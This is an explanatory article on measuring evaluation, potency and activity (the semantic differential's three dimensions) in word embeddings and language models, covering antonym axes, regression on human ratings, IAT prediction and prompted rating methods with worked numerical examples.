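# Measuring evaluation, potency and activity in language models

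## The semantic differential and its three dimensions

The semantic differential is a questionnaire that measures the connotations of words. A person rates a concept, such as "mother" or "policeman", on scales between opposite adjectives like good and bad, strong and weak, or fast and slow. The American psychologist Charles Osgood developed the method in the 1950s and described it, with George Suci and Percy Tannenbaum, in *The Measurement of Meaning* (1957). They found that people's answers on dozens of scales reduce largely to three dimensions: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive), or EPA for short.

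Researchers now look for the same dimensions in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Some researchers ask a model to fill in the scales, while others search for the dimensions in the numbers the model uses to represent words. Both groups hope to learn which people, groups and ideas a model treats as good, powerful or active, and whether this affects what the model does. "Attitude" here means a measurable association or disposition, and using the word does not imply that a model feels anything.

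### From many scales to three factors

Each scale has seven positions, with neutral in the middle. Many scales apply to their concepts only as metaphors. Tzeng's *A Quantitative Method for Separation of Semantic Subspaces* gives the examples of rating sympathy from hot to cold and a tornado from fair to unfair. Nobody can answer such questions from facts, and psychologists have generally assumed that people answer them from feeling. If so, the ratings capture the emotional side of a word's meaning and leave out most of its dictionary definition.

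The next step is factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few hidden quantities behind many correlated measurements. Suppose that concepts with high ratings on "good" also tend to get high ratings on "nice" and "sweet", while their ratings on "strong" go up and down independently. One hidden quantity could then account for the first group of scales, and a different one for "strong". With three such quantities, or factors, the model for the rating of a concept on a given scale is

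rating ≈ *a*·E + *b*·P + *c*·A + remainder

where E, P and A are the concept's scores on the factors, and *a*, *b* and *c* are the scale's loadings, which say how heavily that scale draws on each factor. Good–bad loads mostly on evaluation, strong–weak on potency, active–passive on activity. The arithmetic supplies no names. Researchers choose the names after looking at which scales load together, and they also choose how many factors to keep and how to rotate them, since any rotation of the same three axes reproduces the ratings equally well.

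An early test used 50 scales, and according to *Bi-dimensional semantic scales*, a later paper on the method, two different factor analyses of them converged on the same three factors. The psychologist Leon James, who worked on the later cross-cultural research, puts the share of variation that the three factors explain in American English at 60 to 65 percent. James (2015), in *The Affect of Symbols*, regards this as both the strength and the weakness of the technique. Three factors are far too few to tell apart the thousands of words a speaker knows, so the instrument fails as a general measure of meaning. As a measure of affect it gains from having so few, because the same three numbers apply to people, objects, sounds and works of art. (Some later researchers argue that other dimensions fit English better.)

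### Other languages, and narrower sets of concepts

The three factors might have been specific to English, so Osgood and his colleagues repeated the work abroad with about 100 concepts and some 60 scales per language. In each place they collected adjectives from local speakers, instead of translating the American scales, and kept the adjectives that were frequent, varied and independent of one another. James reports that evaluation, potency and activity appeared in every language community studied, up to 28 in all.

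The project also produced a short form with twelve scales, four for each factor. In American English, helpful–unhelpful, nice–awful, good–bad and sweet–sour measure evaluation; big–small, strong–weak, powerful–powerless and deep–shallow measure potency; and young–old, fast–slow, alive–dead and noisy–quiet measure activity. The Hindi version from Delhi includes nectarlike–poisonous among its evaluation scales. The same pair can measure different factors in different languages. Hard–soft measures potency in the original American work but activity in the Japanese short form. The three factors recur across languages, but anyone who builds a measure from translated adjectives has to recheck which factor each pair measures.

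Evaluation is also easier to measure than potency or activity. James tried to replace the adjectives with 64 pairs of abstract drawings, which students in five countries used to rate 50 concepts. Several drawings measured evaluation well in all five countries. The results for potency and activity were weaker, and usable drawings had to come from each culture separately.

The three-factor result comes from long, mixed lists of concepts, and it holds less well when all the concepts are of one kind. Tzeng reanalysed the ratings that 50 men had given to 25 concepts, mostly types of person, on 59 scales. Tzeng found evaluation, potency and activity, along with four further factors named morality, predictability, humility and sociability. Mayerberg and Bean (1978), in *Two Types of Factors in the Analysis of Semantic Differential Attitude Data*, had 584 first-year students rate three concepts about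 the self and three about studying, using five scales for each of the standard dimensions. The fifteen scales formed many small clusters instead of three factors. This problem is usually called concept-scale interaction, because a scale's meaning and its relation to other scales change with the concept being rated. It matters for research on models, which often concerns a single kind of concept, such as social groups. A researcher who averages "strong", "big" and "deep" into one potency score for nationalities assumes that these scales belong together for nationalities.

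### What the second and third numbers add

Sociologists have collected EPA ratings for thousands of words, by convention on a scale from −4.3 to 4.3. Jung and Hoey (2017), in *Socio-Affective Agents as Models of Human Behaviour in the Networked Prisoner's Dilemma*, quote two entries from a lexicon compiled at Indiana University in 2002–2004. "Professor" has the profile [1.7, 1.8, 0.5] and "student" [1.8, 0.7, 1.2]. The squared distance between the two words is the sum of the squared differences:

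| Dimension | Professor | Student | Difference | Squared | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 1.7 | 1.8 | −0.1 | 0.01 | 0.6% |
| Potency | 1.8 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.21 | 70.8% |
| Activity | 0.5 | 1.2 | −0.7 | 0.49 | 28.7% |
| Total | | | | 1.71 | |

A measure of evaluation alone would treat the two words as near synonyms. Nearly everything that separates them lies in potency and activity: Americans see professors as about as nice as students, more powerful and less lively. Not every pair looks like this. Jung and Hoey also give "friend" as [2.8, 1.9, 1.4] and "scrooge" as [−2.2, −0.2, −0.5]. Their squared distance is 33.02, and evaluation accounts for 25 of it, or about three quarters. For friends and scrooges a single good-or-bad score does most of the work. (The calculation counts one point on any dimension as equal to one point on any other, which is a convenience and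 not something anyone has discovered about people.)

### Two neighbouring schemes

Much of the research on language models uses three other dimensions, taken from the psychology of emotion: valence, arousal and dominance (VAD). Valence, or pleasantness, corresponds closely to evaluation. Arousal, or intensity, corresponds roughly to activity, and dominance, or the sense of control, corresponds roughly to potency.

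The looseness comes partly from the question raters answer. On the semantic differential they judge what a thing is like, while for some widely used VAD norms they report how they feel while reading the word. Lightning is powerful, but a reader may well feel powerless against it, in which case the word scores high on potency and low on dominance. Arousal has a similar complication, because very pleasant and very unpleasant words both excite people, whether or not the things they name are fast or noisy. Valence and dominance also rise together in such norms, since words that make people happy tend to make them feel in control. Dominance scores therefore add less independent information than they would if the three dimensions were separate.

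Research on stereotypes has settled on two dimensions, warmth and competence. In the stereotype content model, warmth concerns a group's intentions and competence its ability to carry them out. Americans tend to see elderly people as warm but incompetent and rich people as competent but cold. Kervyn, Fiske and Yzerbyt (2013), in *Integrating the stereotype content model (warmth and competence) and the Osgood semantic differential*, asked 73 American adults how most Americans view 23 social groups, and correlated the two sets of dimensions across the groups:

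| | Warmth | Competence |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Potency | −0.38 | 0.49 |
| Activity | 0.08 | −0.17 |

Evaluation rises with both warmth and competence. Potency rises with competence and falls with warmth, though its relation with warmth was only marginally significant. Kervyn and colleagues had predicted this pattern because they picture evaluation and potency as the diagonals of a square whose sides are warmth and competence. This is another example of the freedom to rotate axes, since both pairs describe the same plane. The fit is rough because evaluation is much closer to warmth than to competence, and a true diagonal would be equally close to both.

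Activity does not map consistently onto warmth or competence. Across the 23 real groups, it had no significant correlation with either, and the groups at its extremes were all defined by age, with the elderly rated lowest and children, teenagers and young people rated highest. In a second study, Kervyn and colleagues invented an immigrant group, the "Wallonians". Describing the group as competent rather than incompetent raised its activity rating from 2.57 to 4.73 on a seven-point scale. Osgood's team had noticed that for social objects, potency and activity tend to merge into a single factor, which they called dynamism. In measurements of how language models represent social groups, activity is therefore likely to be the least stable of the three dimensions.

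### Attitudes, explicit and implicit

Osgood identified a person's attitude toward something with its position on the evaluation factor. This fits the usual definition of an attitude in psychology, a tendency to view something with favour or disfavour, and makes attitudes easy to score. But it leaves out differences in potency, which were large in the experiment with the Wallonians. Readers who learned that the group was competent and cold rated it 3.25 on evaluation and 5.39 on potency, while readers who learned that it was incompetent and warm rated it 3.18 and 2.84. By Osgood's definition, the two sets of readers had almost the same attitude. Yet in the stereotype content model, people envy the first kind of group and pity the second, and they are unlikely to treat the two alike.

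Evaluative scales can measure different things. Mayerberg and Bean asked 311 graduate students to rate algebra, statistics and four related subjects on fourteen evaluative scales. Across the subjects, useful, valuable and important formed one cluster, simple and easy formed another, and good–bad was separate from both. A student may find statistics valuable but difficult, and an average over all fourteen scales hides that difference. A single score also doesn't show how firmly someone holds an attitude, or whether a middling score reflects indifference or a mixture of strong feelings.

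People can also distort their answers to questionnaires. Psychologists therefore distinguish explicit attitudes, which people report when asked, from implicit attitudes, which researchers infer from performance on an indirect task. The best-known task is the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which Anthony Greenwald and colleagues introduced in 1998. A participant sorts words as fast as possible with two keys. In one round, flowers and pleasant words share one key while insects and unpleasant words share the other. In another round, flowers and insects swap keys. Most people sort faster when flowers share a key with pleasant words, and researchers use the time difference to measure the association. They have used the same design with social groups in place of flowers and insects.

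Language models have no measure comparable to human response time. A model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and does essentially the same amount of calculation for each, however odd the pairing. How long an answer takes depends on the hardware and the number of tokens. Models that write out their reasoning before they answer write more on some questions than on others, but the length of a text has many causes besides the strength of an association. "Implicit" therefore needs a definition that does not depend on speed. For a model, an implicit attitude is an evaluative association that a researcher reads from the model's vectors or from an indirect task, and an explicit attitude is the model's answer when someone asks for its view. The distinction concerns how the researcher obtained the measurement, and does not assume that a model has an unconscious or that the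 indirect result is more genuine.

### The kinds of vector

A vector is a list of numbers, which one can picture as a point or a direction in a space with many dimensions. Three kinds of vector matter for this research.

A word embedding is a single fixed vector for a word, which a program learns from the words that occur near it in a large body of text. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. "Bank" has the same vector whether the text is about rivers or loans.

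A language model's token embedding matrix is a table with one vector for every token the model can handle. The model starts processing a text by looking up the vectors for its tokens. At this stage, the surrounding sentence has not affected the vectors.

A hidden state is the vector that a language model computes for a token after one of its layers. It depends on context, so "bank" has different hidden states in a sentence about fishing and in one about mortgages. It also differs from layer to layer, so a researcher has to choose which layer to examine.

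### Reliability, agreement and prediction

Any method of measuring attitudes from a model's answers or vectors has to pass three tests that psychologists have long applied to their own instruments.

A measure is reliable if it gives about the same result when only irrelevant details change. One common check is whether scales meant to measure the same thing give similar results. Kervyn and colleagues began with three potency scales for their 23 groups and found an agreement of only 0.61 out of a maximum of 1. Dropping the obvious–subtle scale raised this to 0.74, still well below the 0.97 for evaluation. Researchers can run similar checks on a model by rewording the question, reversing the scale or using other pairs of opposites. If "nurse" moves from strong to weak when the adjectives change places, the score reflects the layout of the question.

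The second test is agreement with human ratings, usually measured as the correlation across many words between the model's scores and a published lexicon. Each dimension needs its own correlation, because a model can do well on evaluation, the easiest of the three, and still do poorly on potency. The lexicon also reflects when its ratings were collected and who gave them. If a model's scores differ from Indiana ratings from 2002–2004, the model may be wrong about connotations, or it may have learned from people for whom the words had different connotations.

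Predictive validity, the degree to which a measurement predicts behaviour it did not record, is the hardest to establish. An example is whether a model whose vectors place a group low on evaluation also writes less warm references for applicants from that group. A measure can be reliable and closely match human ratings without predicting such behaviour. Psychologists still dispute how well the IAT predicts behaviour.

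## Reading the dimensions from word embeddings

Programs such as Word2Vec and GloVe, which most of this research uses, learn word embeddings from billions of words of text, without any human ratings. They give each word a vector of about 300 numbers. Connotation gets into the vectors because people use different words to write about things they like and things they dislike. "Holiday" tends to occur near "lovely" and "enjoy", and "famine" near "suffering" and "deaths". If an embedding contains evaluation, potency and activity, they lie along directions that run across all 300 numbers rather than in any single number. Researchers look for those directions using either opposite adjectives or human ratings.

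### Axes built from antonyms

This method copies the semantic differential. A researcher picks pairs of antonyms for a dimension, subtracts one vector from the other in each pair, and averages the differences into an axis. Here is an example for potency with invented vectors of three numbers instead of 300:

| Word | Vector |
|---|---|
| strong | (3, 1, 2) |
| weak | (1, 1, 2) |
| powerful | (4, 2, 1) |
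| powerless | (2, 3, 1) |
| lion | (2, 1, 2) |
| kitten | (−1, 2, 2) |

Strong minus weak is (2, 0, 0), and powerful minus powerless is (2, −1, 0). The subtraction removes what the two words in each pair share, such as the third number here. The average of the differences, (2, −0.5, 0), is the potency axis.

The researcher then projects other words on the axis, usually by cosine similarity. This is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, and it runs from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction). The axis has length 2.06, and "lion" and "kitten" both have length 3:

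lion: (2×2 + 1×(−0.5) + 2×0) / (3 × 2.06) = 0.57

kitten: (−1×2 + 2×(−0.5) + 2×0) / (3 × 2.06) = −0.49

The lion comes out strong and the kitten weak, and nobody had to rate either of them.

The words at the two ends of an axis don't need to form pairs, because the average of the differences between paired words equals the difference between the two groups' averages. Gruzdeva and Surov (2025), in *Machine-semantic differential*, subtracted the average of "bad", "wrong", "poor" and "negative" from the average of "good", "right", "well" and "positive" to get an evaluation axis. For potency and activity they used groups of words about novelty, action and results. They mapped 105 emotion words in two Russian embeddings and one English one. The maps matched the researchers' labels 82 percent of the time on whether an emotion was good or bad, and 61 percent of the time on which of three functional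 classes it belonged to. Because the researchers assigned the labels themselves and dropped words that were hard to classify, this is weak evidence about how other people would rate the words.

The method assumes that roughly the same difference separates every pair, and that a direction found among adjectives also orders nouns like "lion". It also treats the two poles as mirror images. *Whose Centre Holds?* (2026), a study of race dimensions in embeddings, questions this last assumption, which is also doubtful for potency. People would not necessarily call a word neutral if its cosine is zero.

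### Regression from vectors to ratings

The other method starts from words that people have already rated. Bhatia and Walasek (2023), in *Predicting implicit attitudes with natural language data*, used published valence ratings of 13,915 English words, on a scale from 1 to 9. They fitted the equation

*V* = β₀ + β·*w*

where *V* is a word's rating, *w* its vector, and β a list of 300 weights, one for each number in the vector. With so many weights, an ordinary regression can fit accidents in the data. Bhatia and Walasek therefore used ridge regression, which chooses the weights that minimise

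Σ(*V* − β₀ − β·*w*)² + λ‖β‖²

The first term is the total squared error, and the second is a penalty for large weights. The researcher sets the strength of the penalty, λ. Once fitted, the equation predicts a rating for any word that has a vector. The predictions correlated with the human ratings at 0.79 on words left out of the fitting.

Suppose a regression on potency ratings gave β₀ = 0.2 and β = (1, −0.4, 0.1) for the invented vectors. It would then predict 0.2 + 2 − 0.4 + 0.2 = 2.0 for "lion" and 0.2 − 1 − 0.8 + 0.2 = −1.4 for "kitten". These predictions are on the raters' scale, whereas a cosine of 0.57 does not correspond to a fixed number of scale points.

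The regression weights β also define an axis in the embedding. This axis usually recovers more than one built from antonyms because it draws on thousands of words. An axis built from four antonym pairs reflects any oddity of those eight words, such as a special use of "deep" in financial news. In a regression, most such oddities cancel out, and the weights can discount features of the vectors that vary between words but are unrelated to the ratings.

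This method requires someone to collect ratings first. It also assumes that the ratings vary roughly linearly with the vectors and that new words resemble the rated ones. The regression uses anything that correlates with the ratings, whether or not it belongs to the dimension.

This method works better for some dimensions than for others. In *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space*, Plisiecki (2026) used GloVe vectors trained on 42 billion tokens of web text to fit regressions to the valence, arousal and dominance ratings of the same 13,915 words, leaving out words that had no vector. The fitted values correlated with the ratings at 0.73 for valence, 0.67 for dominance and 0.58 for arousal.

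### Predicting EPA ratings

Sociologists had a practical reason to try these methods on evaluation, potency and activity. Affect control theory predicts how people behave toward one another from the EPA profiles of the words for them and their actions, so it needs a rated dictionary for every culture it covers. At the usual minimum of 25 raters per word, a dictionary of 5,000 words requires 125,000 ratings, which take the raters about 400 hours in total.

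Austin van Loon and Jeremy Freese report four studies of the problem in *Word Embeddings Reveal How Fundamental Sentiments Structure Natural Language* (2023). Their main dictionary came from workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk, who in 2015 rated 968 identities (words for kinds of people, such as "boss"), 853 behaviours and 660 modifiers. In the first study they derived scores from Word2Vec vectors. In the second they trained a neural network to predict the ratings from Word2Vec and GloVe vectors. Its predictions were substantially better than those in the first study, most of all for potency and activity. The network did about as well in the third study, on newly collected ratings.

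In the fourth study, van Loon and Freese switched to BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT computes hidden states instead of fixed vectors, but the results were similar to those from Word2Vec and GloVe. Mostafavi, Porter and Robinson (2022), in *Using Context-Dependent Embedding to Derive Fundamental Sentiments*, suspected that van Loon and Freese had given BERT too little context by taking their vectors from fragments such as "assailant is", which yield one estimate per word.

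Context matters because a word's connotations can change with its role. In the dictionary that Mostafavi and colleagues used, a judge is good and very powerful (1.15 on evaluation, 2.53 on potency), while to judge someone is bad and only mildly powerful (−1.83 and 0.71). For words that name both an identity and a behaviour, the two ratings correlate at 0.73 for evaluation, 0.55 for potency and only 0.40 for activity. A word embedding has one vector for both uses, so when their ratings differ, any rating predicted from that vector must be wrong for at least one of them.

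Mostafavi and colleagues therefore generated sentences about social events, such as "happy employee greets bossy employer". A small neural network used BERT's vector for the whole sentence to predict fifteen numbers, three for each of the five rated words. Training adjusted both BERT and this network. To rate a new word, the researchers placed it in many sentences and averaged the predictions. They tested the method on words held out from training, alongside earlier methods. The first four rows of the table give correlations with the human ratings for 139 identities. The last two show how closely older surveys agree with the same dictionary, on somewhat over 300 identities each.

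| Source of the scores | Evaluation | Potency | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym axes, combined by a regression | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| Regression from word embeddings | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Van Loon and Freese's BERT model | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Mostafavi and colleagues' BERT model | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Indiana students, 2002–2003 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Texas students, 1998 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

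For identities, antonym axes capture a good part of evaluation but almost none of activity. They do better on modifiers, with correlations of 0.87 for evaluation, 0.86 for potency and 0.57 for activity, perhaps because most modifiers are adjectives, like the antonyms themselves. For behaviours, however, van Loon and Freese's model predicted evaluation slightly better than the new model did (0.90 against 0.87). It may have had an advantage because it was trained on a different dictionary, which probably contained some of the test words.

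The low figures for activity may partly reflect unstable ratings rather than failures of the models. In the Texas row, two groups of Americans surveyed some fifteen years apart agreed on the activity of identities at only 0.54.

Mostafavi and colleagues conclude that their model estimates EPA values about as well as a new survey would. This is too generous for evaluation. On behaviours the model's average error for evaluation was 0.73 points, while the three older surveys differed from the dictionary by 0.53 to 0.68. For potency and activity of behaviours, the model came closer than any of the surveys. But those surveys date from 1978 to 2003, and a new one with similar raters would presumably agree better than they do. (The model's estimates for both senses of "judge" are within 0.1 of the human ratings, against a typical error of about half a point on held-out words. "Judge" was probably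 among the training words.)

Because BERT was trained on the ratings, the experiment shows that it can learn to predict connotations, but not whether the original model already associated judges with power. Researchers studying a model's attitudes want to know about such existing associations.

These experiments are now mostly of historical interest. BERT has 336 million parameters, far fewer than current chatbots, and researchers can now ask a chatbot to rate a new list of words on the scales. Some research on vectors now looks inside language models, where the same projection works on the token embedding matrix. Other researchers still use word embeddings but have improved the axes.

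### Embeddings and the Implicit Association Test

Bhatia and Walasek asked whether word vectors could predict people's implicit attitudes. They used about 200,000 completed sessions from Project Implicit, a research organisation that runs the IAT online. The sessions covered 95 different tests, each comparing two concepts, such as dogs and cats or astrology and science. The researchers tried to predict the average score on each test by applying their valence regression to the two concepts and taking the difference between the predicted ratings.

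This difference correlated with the average IAT scores at 0.51. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance explained, which makes it easier to compare predictors:

| Predictor of average IAT scores | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Cosine similarity to the good and bad words used in the IAT | 0.13 |
| Cosine similarity to 13,914 rated words, split into good and bad | 0.20 |
| Valence regression | 0.26 |
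| Self-reported preference, the best single explicit measure | 0.24 |
| Self-reported preference and valence regression together | 0.41 |

The first row is the Word Embedding Association Test, a common measure of bias in embeddings. Measuring cosine similarity to only the ten best-rated and ten worst-rated words worked poorly. The two worst-rated words in the list are "pedophile" and "rapist", so a short list of extreme words may represent sexual crime more than badness in general.

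The vectors predicted implicit attitudes only slightly better than people's explicit attitudes did. Self-reported preference corresponds to a correlation of about 0.49, well inside the 95 percent confidence interval for the vectors (0.34 to 0.65). The vectors and people's stated preferences evidently capture different parts of the IAT result, because adding the vectors to a regression that already included all eleven explicit measures raised the adjusted R² from 0.26 to 0.37.

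The vectors were also worse at predicting explicit attitudes than implicit ones. Their best result for explicit attitudes was 0.13, for what people believed their culture thinks of the two concepts. This is odd, because the regression was fitted to valence ratings, which are themselves explicit answers. Bhatia and Walasek's explanation is that most of the rated words are uncontroversial, so implicit and explicit judgments of them agree, and the regression learns how language marks good and bad in general. On contested subjects, people's explicit answers differ from the associations in language, but the regression's predictions still reflect those associations.

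The vectors explained 55 percent of the variance for tests that presented concepts as words, but only 12 percent for tests that used pictures. Picture tests have no words to look up, so Bhatia and Walasek had to use a label such as "old people" instead. In word tests, the participants and the regression were given the same words, so some of the agreement may come from those particular words rather than from attitudes toward the concept behind them. All the scores are averages over many people, so the results don't show that vectors can predict an individual's attitudes.

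### What can go wrong with an axis

The choice of antonyms can change the scores considerably. Suppose the researcher in the potency example adds big–small as a third pair, with "big" at (1, 3, 2) and "small" at (1, 1, 2). The new difference is (0, 2, 0), and the axis becomes (1.33, 0.33, 0). The score for "lion" rises from 0.57 to 0.73, and the score for "kitten" rises from −0.49 to −0.16, which makes it only slightly weak.

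Andrei Boutyline and Ethan Johnston, in *Forging Better Axes* (2023), looked for a way to detect bad sets of antonyms in advance. Their best measure, PairDir, tests whether the differences within the pairs are parallel. One can calculate it as the average cosine between the differences. In the example it is 0.89 for the original two pairs and falls to 0.15 with big–small. According to the documentation of text2map's *test_anchors*, an R function that calculates PairDir, Boutyline and Johnston found that PairDir consistently explained the accuracy of an axis better than other measures of reliability. *A Simulation-Based Slope Metric for Anchor List Reliability in Word Embedding Spaces* (2026) has since proposed an alternative meant to be easy to interpret.

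A high PairDir doesn't prove that the axis measures the intended dimension. If the first word in every pair is more common than the second, the differences may be parallel partly because of word frequency. PairDir also doesn't use the words the researcher wants to score, so it can't detect concept-scale interaction.

Opposites also tend to occur in similar contexts. Coffee, currencies and arguments can all be strong or weak, so the two adjectives share many neighbours and get similar vectors. The invented vectors for "strong" and "weak" have a cosine of 0.87. Subtracting two similar vectors leaves a short difference, and a little noise in either vector can make up a large part of it. Lucy, Tadimeti and Bamman addressed this in *Discovering Differences in the Representation of People using Contextualized Semantic Axes* by building axes from BERT's hidden states. They used only sentences in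 which BERT predicted synonyms, not antonyms, for the masked adjective. For example, the vector for "beautiful" comes from sentences where "ugly" would be out of place.

Human ratings can also improve an axis. *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments* (Erk and Apidianaki, 2024) combines antonyms with ratings of where words fall on a dimension such as size or danger. This markedly improved performance, especially on dimensions where antonyms alone worked badly. Neu, Dillon and Erk compute axes from ratings alone.

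Word frequency causes a more systematic error, because a word's vector reflects how common the word is as well as what it means. "Nice" is much more common than "awful", so the difference between their vectors points partly from rare words to common ones. A rare word may then score low on evaluation without being unpleasant. Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing antonyms that are about equally common, or by removing the direction in which the vectors vary most.

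Rare words and phrases have unreliable vectors because the training text contains few examples of them. Bhatia and Walasek's regression rated "old people" above "young people", the opposite of the IAT result, which they attribute to the rarity of the phrases. It also rated Pepsi above Coke, again contrary to the IAT. They suspect that the vector for "coke" also reflected the word's use for the drug and the fuel.

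*When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs about People?* (Joseph and Morgan, 2020) compared many ways of building axes with a survey in which 247 people rated 57 identities on seventeen dimensions, including evaluation, potency and activity. Accuracy depended more on the dimension being measured than on the method. For example, embeddings reproduced beliefs about gender much better than beliefs about race. They were also more accurate for extreme or widely shared beliefs, provided the researcher had found a good measurement method. Choosing antonyms carefully therefore helps, but it can't recover an association that barely appears in the text. Mild or disputed views of a group are the hardest to measure, and they are often the ones a researcher most wants to know about.

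### Prediction and measurement

The regressions with the best correlations are not necessarily the best measuring instruments. In *The Prediction-Measurement Gap*, Plisiecki (2026) argues that researchers have built and judged word vectors mainly by how well they predict things or retrieve documents, and that measurement has further requirements. Directions should stay stable when the corpus changes slightly, and a researcher should be able to trace them back to words to see what they represent. The vectors should respond to meaning and ignore frequency, punctuation and spelling. Plisiecki suggests a test for each requirement, such as asking people who don't know the intended dimension to describe the words at its end, but doesn't run the tests.

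Word embeddings have some advantages over the hidden states of newer models. A researcher can inspect the words nearest to any direction. Hidden states distinguish the senses of a word, but they also contain information about grammar and position.

The dominance direction from Plisiecki's regressions correlates fairly well with the ratings, at 0.67, but the words at its two ends differ in goodness at least as much as in power. The high end includes "wonderful", "superb" and "professionalism", and the low end includes "cholera", "ghastly" and "suicidal". When Plisiecki placed 27 emotions on the three directions, using 58,009 Reddit comments, dominance and valence correlated at 0.96.

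A little information about dominance remains once valence is removed. Anger and fear are almost equally unpleasant in this space, at −0.45 and −0.44, but their dominance scores are −0.35 and −0.44. Anger scores slightly higher on dominance than its valence predicts (+0.06), and fear slightly lower (−0.04). One would expect anger to rank above fear, but the differences are small. Anyone who reports a dominance or potency score from an embedding should check how much of it remains after removing evaluation.

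Even a perfect instrument of this kind would measure only how a corpus uses words. Plisiecki notes that questionnaire items about sympathy can make the trait look unpleasant because they mention other people's suffering. Word vectors record which words appear together, so this can happen even if nobody disapproves of sympathy. A word embedding is a table of numbers and does not generate text. If a group scores low on evaluation in vectors trained on news, the score is evidence about how the news describes that group. A chatbot may have learned from similar text, but its developers also train it to answer in particular ways, and vectors computed from the news can't reflect that training.

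## Asking a language model to fill in the scales

A researcher can have a chatbot fill in the questionnaire by describing a scale, naming a word and asking for a number. These prompted ratings require no vectors or regression, and they work for any word or phrase. They are harder to interpret, however, because they also reflect the chatbot's training as an assistant. A rating may depend as much on how the model learned to answer questions as on what it associates with the word.

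### From a prompt to a number

Most researchers take the instructions that people received in an earlier study and add a request to answer with a number only. Conde, González and colleagues (2025) did this for arousal in *Psycholinguistic Word Features*, asking the model how arousing it thinks a word is, from 1 to 9. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) used instructions from a different study and asked the model to rate how it felt while reading the word. The first wording is about the word and the second is about the reader, which is also how potency differs from dominance in human ratings. A model returns a plausible number with either wording.

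The order of the poles matters too. Suppose a model would rate "nurse" at *T* on a seven-point scale from weak to strong, but it also leans toward high numbers by an amount *b*, whatever they stand for, so it answers *T* + *b*. If the researcher swaps the labels so that 7 means weak, the model answers (8 − *T*) + *b*, which converts to *T* − *b* on the original scale. The average of the two converted scores is *T*, and half their difference is *b*. For example, a model that answers 6 in the original order and 4 in the swapped order has *T* = 5 and *b* = 1. Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) asked all their questions in both orders for this reason in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*.

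The last choice is how to get a number out of the model, which computes a probability for every token that could come next. The researcher can take the most probable number, or let the model draw one at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls this: at 0 the model always gives the most probable answer, and at 1 it samples from the probabilities as they are. The researcher can also skip the draw and calculate the average

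*R* = Σ *k*·*p*(*k*) / Σ *p*(*k*)

where *k* runs over the numbers on the scale and *p*(*k*) is the probability of each. The denominator corrects for any probability that the model gives to words instead of numbers. Here are invented probabilities for the potency of two words:

| | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Most probable | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 5 | 5.35 |
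| teacher | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0 | 5 | 4.80 |

For "nurse" the sum is 0.4 + 2.5 + 2.1 + 0.35 = 5.35. The most probable answer is the same for both words, and only the average shows that the model rates nurses as stronger. (The average has a blind spot of its own. A model that answers 1 half the time and 7 half the time gets a 4, and so does a model that always answers 4.)

When a company does not reveal the probabilities, researchers sample several answers and average them. Kriegmair and Wulff found that, for all ten of their models, the average of five sampled answers correlated better with human ratings than the single most probable answer did, by 0.032 on average. The wording of the prompt can matter far more. *Investigating the Effects of Valence, Arousal, Concreteness, and Humor on Words Unique to Singapore English* reports that replacing a general prompt with a more specific one raised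 the correlation between GPT-4's valence ratings and people's from 0.40 to 0.76, while weighting by probability then raised it only to 0.78. For arousal, the specific prompt raised the correlation from 0.26 to 0.57, and weighting raised it to 0.59.

The calculation is more complicated for models that write out their reasoning, because the probabilities of the numbers then depend on that reasoning. Researchers often switch reasoning off or keep it short, as Kriegmair and Wulff did. Much of the evidence therefore comes from quick answers, and a current model that reasons at length might answer differently.

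### Agreement with human ratings

In *Affective connotations according to LLMs*, Combs, Dametto and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 to rate words for identities, behaviours, modifiers and settings on evaluation, potency and activity. They did this in three languages and compared the results with ratings by people in the United States, France and Germany. The models' ratings correlated strongly with the human ones but tended to be too extreme. The correlations between the dimensions only loosely resembled those in human ratings. The models generally did better in English, though this advantage varied with the dimension and the type of word.

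Conde and colleagues compared the VAD dimensions in eight models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and several small Llama models, using 5,553 English words. The models generally agreed with people less on dominance than on valence or arousal. Plisiecki's regressions from word embeddings instead predicted arousal least well, though the human ratings came from a different study. Arousal is also hard for people to rate. In *SenseRel* (Cassotti, Baes and colleagues, 2026), two psychologists rated 662 word senses as low, neutral or high. Their ratings correlated at 0.83 for valence and 0.60 for arousal, so we should not expect a model's arousal ratings to correlate with either psychologist's at much above 0.60.

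All three of Combs and colleagues' models date from 2024. Newer models are far better at most tasks, but they may not be better at rating words. *Updating the German Psycholinguistic Word Toolbox with AI-Generated Estimates of Concreteness, Valence, Arousal, Age of Acquisition, and Familiarity* uses GPT-4o-mini partly because, according to its general discussion, more recent GPT models do not seem to produce better ratings, though that comparison did not cover potency.

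### How a high correlation can hide large errors

A correlation shows whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. It is unaffected if one set is stretched, and a single bad error barely changes it. The following evaluation ratings are invented:

| Word | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| friend | 3 | 4 |
| mother | 3 | 4 |
| nurse | 2 | 3 |
| teacher | 2 | 3 |
| neighbour | 1 | 1 |
| boss | 1 | −2 |
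| clerk | 0 | 0 |
| bully | −2 | −3 |
| thief | −2 | −3 |
| murderer | −4 | −4 |

The correlation is 0.93, which most researchers would call excellent, but the model rates a boss close to a thief, while people see a boss as mildly good. The model's scores are also too extreme for six of the ten words. A researcher can correct the extreme scores with a regression that predicts the human ratings from the model's. In this example, the regression moves "friend" from 4 to 3.0, exactly the human rating, but only moves "boss" from −2 to −1.2.

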